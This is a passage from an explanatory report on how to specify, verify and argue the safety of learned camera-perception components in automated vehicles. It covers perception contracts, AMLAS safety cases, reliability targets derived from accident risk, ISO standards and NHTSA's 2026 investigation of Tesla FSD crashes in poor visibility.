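None of the competition's tasks bases its range on experiments with people. An offset of 8/255 is only about 3% of the brightness scale, and nobody would notice a camera shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. People tolerate much wider ranges, but over those ranges the property may be false for many images, in which case no verifier could prove it.

Gaussian noise causes a further problem because each draw with the same variance gives a different image, and the offsets it adds to pixel values have no upper limit. A proof must either cap the offsets, which changes the requirement, or bound the probability that the label changes.

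Brightness is more promising, and the old brute-force method may suit it best. If a change in brightness means adding the same whole number to every pixel value, an image has at most 511 versions, including the original. An engineer could discard those with a Δv above t_p and run the network on the rest. At MobileNet's speed in 2017, this would take at most 23 seconds per image, or under four hours for 598 images. The time depends on how fast the network runs, not how hard it is to analyse, so the method would also work for very large networks. Nobody seems to have combined it with the human thresholds.

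### Changes without a formula

A simple formula can describe artificial frost. If the transformation blends a fixed picture of frost into the image at varying strength, each pixel's value changes linearly between two known values. Real frost and many other image changes have no such formula.

One way around this is to train an image generator, a network that produces such changes from a few input numbers. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network and proves the property for every generator input in a given range. In one of the competition's tasks, a generator distorts handwritten digits, and several programs settled all 72 cases, proving the property in 64 and finding counterexamples in 8. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If its frost doesn't look like real frost, the proof gives little assurance about winter driving.

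Larger networks usually require a weaker guarantee. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also uses a generator to define the changes, but relies on randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many randomly varied versions of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem gives a distance within which it can't change. The margin is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, and it applies to the combined vote rather than to the original classifier's single answer.

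### Perception contracts

All these proofs stop at the component's output, but a car may stay safe even if the output changes slightly. The perception contracts of Miao and colleagues make use of this by permitting a set of outputs, rather than a single one, in each state. Their formal definition starts from a set R of safe states in which a controller with perfect perception can keep the vehicle. A contract must then meet two conditions:

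- **Conformance:** in every state in R and every environment covered, the component's actual output is in the permitted set.
- **Correctness:** whichever permitted output the controller receives, its response keeps the vehicle in R.

Safety follows by induction. If the vehicle starts in R, conformance ensures that the output is in the permitted set, and correctness then ensures that the next state is also in R. The same argument applies to each later step.

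The car's true state is unknown during driving, so Miao and colleagues use the contract to infer which states are possible given the component's output. If the contract permits errors of up to 3 metres in the distance to the car ahead and the component reports 30 metres, the true distance could be anywhere from 27 to 33 metres. The controller acts as if it were 27, the most dangerous possibility. They prove that this keeps the vehicle in R, provided that the component conforms to the contract and that any response safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

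A test of the idea in a driving simulator used one network to find the car ahead and another to find the lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with the networks only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the time to finish them by an average of 2.8%.

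The 12 remaining failures don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes conformance, which failed in all of them. Miao and colleagues trained another network on about 5,000 simulated examples to estimate the possible states, but they didn't prove conformance. On new data, the network's estimate included the true state, as conformance requires, for 91.2% of observations.

Closing this gap would require proving which images each state can produce and what the component outputs for them. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) takes a step toward this by bounding the images that a vehicle's camera can produce in each state, allowing for geometric changes, and using those bounds to calculate where the vehicle could go. Its demonstrations use benchmark control problems rather than road traffic. *VISION-SLS* (2026)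 describes a similar limit in model-based control from camera images, where methods with guarantees mostly apply to simple systems with few variables or have to treat perception and control separately.

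## Safety arguments and evidence from vehicles on the road

Tests and proofs of the preservation requirements cover a single component, but whether a pedestrian gets hurt depends on the whole vehicle. A component can pass and still make a car less safe. For example, a manufacturer might replace a detector that finds 99% of pedestrians in clear weather and 97% in frost with one that finds 95% in both. The new detector satisfies correctness preservation, which the old one violated, but it misses more pedestrians in both conditions.

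### Safety arguments and AMLAS

Engineers connect claims about components to claims about the whole vehicle in a safety argument, also called a safety case. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It might start with the claim that a car doesn't hit people at pedestrian crossings, then break this into smaller claims, such as ones about detection and braking, until each has a test result or other evidence to support it.

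*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a process for building the part of the argument that concerns a learned component. Engineers begin with the safety requirements for the whole system and work through six stages:

1. define the component's role in the system;
2. write its safety requirements;
3. collect data for training and testing;
4. train the model;
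5. verify the trained model against the requirements;
6. integrate it into the system.

At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template argument with the evidence they have gathered. If a result is poor, they may have to return to the data, the training or the requirements.

Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025) say in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* that AMLAS does not adequately address changes in the surroundings. Frost or dimmer light can lower a component's performance after release and lead to accidents. They propose AMLAS-r, an extension of AMLAS for arguing that performance will remain "reasonably unaffected" by such changes.

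The preservation requirements are one way to turn "reasonably unaffected" into numbers. They would fit most naturally in the second stage, with the experiments on people as the reason for the thresholds, and the sampling test or proof would belong in the fifth. The argument would still need other claims:

- The chosen transformations cover the changes that the car will meet.
- Artificial frost and fog resemble the real thing closely enough.
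- People glancing at photographs are a fair guide to what a driver could recognise.
- The component performs well enough on clear images for the car to be safe.

A preservation test supplies no evidence for the last claim. Even if a detector's recall doesn't fall in frost, someone still has to work out how many missed pedestrians the rest of the car can compensate for. *The Missing Link* (2022) describes this as a general problem. Researchers had proposed safety cases for learned perception components, but safety cases for automated driving state requirements for the whole system, and no argument connected the two.

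*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* aims to present a complete safety case for the learned pedestrian detector in an automatic emergency brake. It uses AMLAS and ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, but treats both as high-level guidance whose details engineers have to work out for each case.

### Requirements from operating conditions

One source of those details is a list of the conditions in which the car will drive. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching each performance requirement to a defined set of camera problems. In its example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians on or near it, in their correct positions, under all the conditions in the set. That distance is reasonable for a car in town, since a car with a reaction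 time of one second and braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres from about 73 km/h.

The sets come from an existing list of thirty factors that can degrade a car's camera. Shahbeigi and colleagues keep the factors that alter the brightness or position of pixels and drop those that affect only the frame rate or cause lost frames. Experts give each factor a few possible states, such as "normal", "low" and "high" for scratches on the lens. A table then lists the combinations of states within each of five groups:

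| Group | Example | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in manufacture | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Use | Scratches, dirt | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the rest of the car | Distortion by the windshield | 24 |

Each row of the full table is a condition under which the performance requirement must hold, so a tester can report coverage as the share of rows tested. Unlike a single average score, a row-by-row record shows which conditions nobody has tested.

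The 252 rows are manageable only because each row combines factors from one group. No row has a scratched lens in low light, for example, because scratches are in the use group and low light is in the environment group. Combining all five groups would give about 80.6 million rows, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical ones to future work. Even the total of 252 depends on a rule for removing impossible combinations that the paper doesn't fully settle. Assuming that a vehicle impact always displaces the camera reduces the use group from 144 combinations to 108. But the paper also links lens scratches to obstructions, although one of its printed rows has scratches without an obstruction. Two teams applying these links differently would report different coverage for the same tests.

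The definitions of the states are a bigger problem. Scratching is "low" if AI perception tolerates it and "high" if it impairs object detection. A weak component would therefore get an easy requirement, unless the engineer defined "low" as damage that doesn't measurably affect people.

The last row for use combines heavy obstruction with heavy scratching. Object detection is impaired there by definition, so requiring the detector to work normally makes little sense. A better requirement would be for the system to recognise that the camera's view is impaired and slow the car down or warn the driver. The paper is a proposal with illustrative states and doesn't test a component, so it's still unclear how often engineers would need this kind of requirement.

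### Requirements from accident risk

A list of conditions doesn't determine how many errors are acceptable, so other researchers work backwards from an acceptable accident rate. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) links perception errors to collisions through the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average driving time before a collision. An engineer can use the model to calculate the perception quality needed for a desired MTBF, or the MTBF to expect from a given perception quality.

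In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first derive requirements for the perception system as a whole. They use a model of collision severity to set limits on errors in an object's state, such as its position or speed, and a probability model to set limits on errors about whether an object exists. They then divide these requirements among the system's components using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's joint result among its members.

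A component's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the components could be added. Suppose a camera alone finds 90% of obstacles, a lidar alone finds 80%, and together they find 98%. The camera adds 90 percentage points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, an average of 54. The lidar adds 80 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 44. The two shares sum to the full 98. Each share also depends on the other components, so changing the lidar would change the camera's share even if the camera stayed the same.

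*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Dong, Huang and colleagues, combines the two starting points. It breaks a safety target for the whole system down into targets for its parts using fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of failures would cause an accident. For a learned classifier, the target is a limit on the probability of misclassifying a random input, taking into account how often each kind of input occurs (the operational profile).

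Suppose 90% of a car's driving is in clear weather, where its classifier is wrong on 0.1% of images, and 10% is in fog, where it is wrong on 2%. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%, and more than two-thirds of the errors occur in fog. The same classifier would have a higher overall error rate in a foggier city.

Dong and colleagues also include evidence about robustness, measured as the share of small changes around an input that cause an error. They prefer this measure to a proof that no such change exists, because every practical application involves accepting some risk. Their reasoning also supports an averaged preservation requirement, if the average weights each level of frost or fog by how often it occurs on the road.

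These methods can complement human thresholds. A requirement could take its range of image change from experiments with people, its test situations from the operating conditions, and its allowed number of errors from accident risk. For example, it could limit the share of pedestrians missed at a crossing in frost with a Δv of up to 0.84. The human standard gives little guidance in thick fog at night, but the limit from accident risk still applies if the car is going to drive there.

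### One error in millions of decisions

Reliability targets derived from accident risk can be very demanding. Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated how often a car could mistake a person for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, and still be no riskier than a human driver. Lala starts from a US figure of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, or one in about 1.8 million hours. Lala then assumes 10 safety-critical decisions an hour in good conditions and 100 in city traffic, darkness or bad weather. Dividing the death rate by the decisions per hour gives a limit of one error in 18 million decisions in good conditions and one in 180 million in bad ones, which Lala rounds to one in 10 to 100 million.

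If a component makes no errors in n independent cases, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. This gives the number of error-free cases needed to support each target:

| Error rate | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which Lala calls excellent for machine learning | 3,000 to 30,000 |
| 1 in 18 million (good conditions) | 54 million |
| 1 in 180 million (bad conditions) | 545 million |

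A perfect score on 10,000 pairs, the size of the ResNet50 test, would show only that the error rate is below about one in 3,300, a limit more than 5,000 times Lala's allowance for good conditions. ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points, or one additional error in about 220 images. Such a test can reveal that a component performs poorly on noisy images, but it can't show that a component meets Lala's target.

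The main obstacle is finding 54 million independent scenes with correct labels, since adding frost to one photograph a thousand times gives little information about other photographs. Computing time is a smaller problem, because a program that takes 45 milliseconds per image could process that many in about four weeks. On the road, both targets would take about 5.5 million hours of error-free driving, because the harder conditions involve ten times as many decisions per hour.

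The target depends heavily on its assumptions. Lala attributes every road death to a failure of human perception. If perception caused only half of them, the car could make only half as many errors. Lala also thinks drivers in very difficult conditions make a critical decision every few seconds, which would tighten the target further. But the calculation counts every error as a death. If one missed person in 100 died, the allowance in good conditions would rise to one error in 180,000 decisions.

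A single decision can depend on many images. A car approaching a pedestrian may take dozens, and one miss among them might do no harm. But an engineer can't calculate the chance of missing the pedestrian in every image by multiplying the error rates for the separate images, because frost that hides the pedestrian in one image will probably hide them in the next.

The same problem affects attempts to reach the target with several sensors. If a camera and a radar each missed one obstacle in 10,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in 100 million cases. This calculation fails if the same conditions impair both sensors. Lala considers different sensors promising for detecting obstacles, but thinks such redundancy helps less with the next step, identifying them.

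Lala's numbers are best read as a rough indication of scale, but other safety engineers have similar expectations. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, Pappas, who chaired the committee on the subject, contrasts the 95% or 97% performance that may satisfy machine learning researchers with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ wanted in safety-critical systems. An engineer using that figure would have to decide whether it applies per hour, per decision or per image.

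### Missed pedestrians near and far

An average error rate also counts every missed pedestrian equally, but a car has more time to correct a miss at 100 metres than at 15 metres. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 83 metres from 100 km/h.

In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues assessed pedestrian detection at different distances. They used the CARLA driving simulator to place pedestrians 2 to 120 metres from a car, and trained a segmentation network on 3,450 of the resulting images. On 486 test images with 1,196 pedestrians, the overlap between the network's outlines and the correct ones (IoU) fell roughly linearly with distance.

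They then looked at every pedestrian individually. They argue that missing some distant pedestrians may be acceptable, but that the detector has to find all those who matter for safety. By adjusting how much overlap counted as a detection, they found a setting at which the network detected every pedestrian within a given distance.

This is a more useful way to state a safety requirement than an average over all pedestrians, but the result is modest. The setting was chosen on the same images used to report success, so it needs to be tested on new ones. Even if all 1,196 pedestrians had been near the car and the network had found every one, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be about one in 400. The scenes came from one simulated town in daylight with constant weather. Some of the decline with distance probably comes from IoU itself, which penalizes a given pixel error more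 on small outlines.

Distance is only a rough measure of danger. A person stepping into the road 20 metres away is at greater risk than someone walking along the pavement 10 metres away. Lyssenko and colleagues accept this and describe distance as a first step towards measures that include speed and direction. They also discuss an alternative by Philion and colleagues, which counts an error only if it changes what the car's planning software decides. This comes closer to measuring the actual danger, but testers need the whole vehicle's software to use it, whereas they can check distance with the perception component alone.

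An engineer could apply correctness preservation in the same way at each speed, counting only pedestrians within the car's stopping distance at that speed. Setting the thresholds for frost would require new experiments in which people look for pedestrians at these distances.

### What the standards require

Current standards leave most of these numbers to the developer. ISO 26262, the older standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions such as a broken circuit or a software fault. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that a vehicle can fully meet this standard and still cause an accident if its behaviour is wrong. ISO 21448 covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It applies, for example, when low sun blinds a camera even though nothing in the car has broken.

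The review examined the 2019 version of ISO 21448, under which developers identify events such as bad weather or reflections that could trigger dangerous behaviour, and assess their effects. An annex lists aspects of perception to test but doesn't specify the tests. ISO published a full standard in 2022, but Yu and colleagues find minimal quantitative guidance in it. Shahbeigi and colleagues similarly find that existing frameworks, including ISO 21448 and AMLAS, recognise that robustness matters but don't specify a systematic way to find the range of degraded conditions.

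A developer who has chosen an acceptable accident rate may still have trouble demonstrating it under ISO 21448. To address this, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) analysed the standard in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. They concentrated on developing consistent terminology, which they treat as the basis for any numerical validation. They want a well-defined way to divide the overall risk into parts that engineers can validate separately.

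ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It covers many kinds of learned component, so it could hardly set a limit as specific as one for frost on a particular camera. One approach to aviation certification is to show that a system's intended behaviour is properly defined, that the system behaves that way under foreseeable operating conditions, and that nothing else in it has unacceptable effects on safety. For a camera that helps align an aircraft with the runway, the applicant would still have to specify how much haze is foreseeable and how much error is acceptable.

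Meeting a threshold such as 0.84 for frost could therefore serve as evidence in a safety argument under any of these frameworks, but it wouldn't be enough for a manufacturer to comply with a standard.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reported crashes in poor visibility. FSD is a camera-based system that steers and brakes but requires a driver to supervise it. By March 2026, the number of crashes under investigation had grown to nine, one of them fatal, and NHTSA had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the findings up to that point.

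Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. At the same time, it introduced software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras' view was too poor. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

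Tesla started developing an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA is now investigating the original and updated systems, as well as six more recent incidents. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

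In July 2026, the regulator asked Tesla for much more detail. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) includes questions about

- the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
- the time between a visibility problem first appearing, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert;
- how often the degradation detectors are right, miss a problem or give a false alarm; and
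- why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

These questions resemble the parts of a machine-verifiable requirement. For conditions that vary in severity, NHTSA also asks for the physical values, such as fog density or visibility range, that go with each result. A program could compare these values with a limit, but the letter doesn't set one.

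NHTSA also asked whether several public statements about FSD were accurate, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". This claim is hard to fit into a safety argument, which has to state the environment in which the system is safe. If that environment includes every possible fog condition, no finite set of tests could support the argument. On 6 August 2026, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some of its answers, so the regulator was still collecting evidence about the possible defect.

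The nine crashes are good evidence that this kind of failure occurs, but they don't show how often. NHTSA selected them because visibility was poor, and the records don't show how many times FSD drove through glare or dust without trouble. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more crashes.

### Which failures a preservation requirement could have caught

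The lost vehicles are the most promising case. If a detector finds the car ahead in a clear image but misses it after a tester adds glare or dust, both preservation requirements count the change as an error. A test over the whole range of image changes that people tolerate might have revealed this weakness before release. The test would have needed realistic simulated glare and dust, and enough images with a vehicle ahead for missed detections to affect the average.

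The requirement would apply only if people could still recognise the vehicle, and NHTSA's summaries don't establish this for each crash. In thick dust, for example, a human driver might also have seen nothing. The test might not have flagged a detector that failed to find the vehicle even in the clear image. A test on single images also doesn't check whether the software tracks a vehicle from one image to the next.

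The late warnings need a different requirement, because a degradation detector's output has to change when the view gets bad enough. An engineer could first find the level of glare at which the car's object detector starts to lose vehicles, then require a warning before glare reaches that level, early enough for the driver to react. This limit has to be based on the object detector rather than on human tolerance, because the object detector may fail in glare that a driver can easily see through.

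Testers could use Δv to prepare images with graded levels of damage for testing the warning system. But Δv is measured against an undamaged original, which a moving car doesn't have, so on the road the system would have to estimate visibility from the damaged image or another sensor.

Other failures fall outside both requirements. A car might recognise every cone at a set of roadworks and still drive into the closed lane because its software did not treat them as marking a closure. It might also detect a pedestrian correctly and brake too late. Testing with frost or blur would not reveal either problem, so a safety argument needs separate evidence about planning and control.

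### Human crash rates and human image tests

"As good as a human" can therefore mean at least two things. A crash baseline, like the death rate in Lala's calculation, covers everything that affects driving, including speed, tiredness, alcohol and the choice to stay at home in fog. An image baseline measures only how much an image can change before people recognise its contents less well.

A vehicle can meet one baseline and fail the other. A car that never speeds or gets tired might crash far less often per mile than people do, but occasionally miss a lorry in glare that almost any human driver would have seen. Another car could recognise objects as well as people do under every kind of frost, but still crash more often because it follows other vehicles too closely.

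The crash baseline is closer to what passengers and pedestrians care about, but it averages over all driving. Dong and colleagues mention the principle that a system should be "globally at least equivalent" to human performance or to a system without AI. Under this principle, a large improvement on clear motorways can offset worse driving in dust. A preservation requirement for dust doesn't allow this, because the component must keep its performance when dust is introduced.

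Crash comparisons also depend on who was driving and where. A fleet that drives mostly on dry motorways should have fewer crashes per mile than the average human driver, even if its software is no better. FSD's crash rate also depends on the supervising driver, who may prevent a crash after the software has failed, so a low rate could reflect attentive drivers more than good perception. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help calculate crash rates. It has also asked for detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, which would be more useful for judging the cameras and their software.
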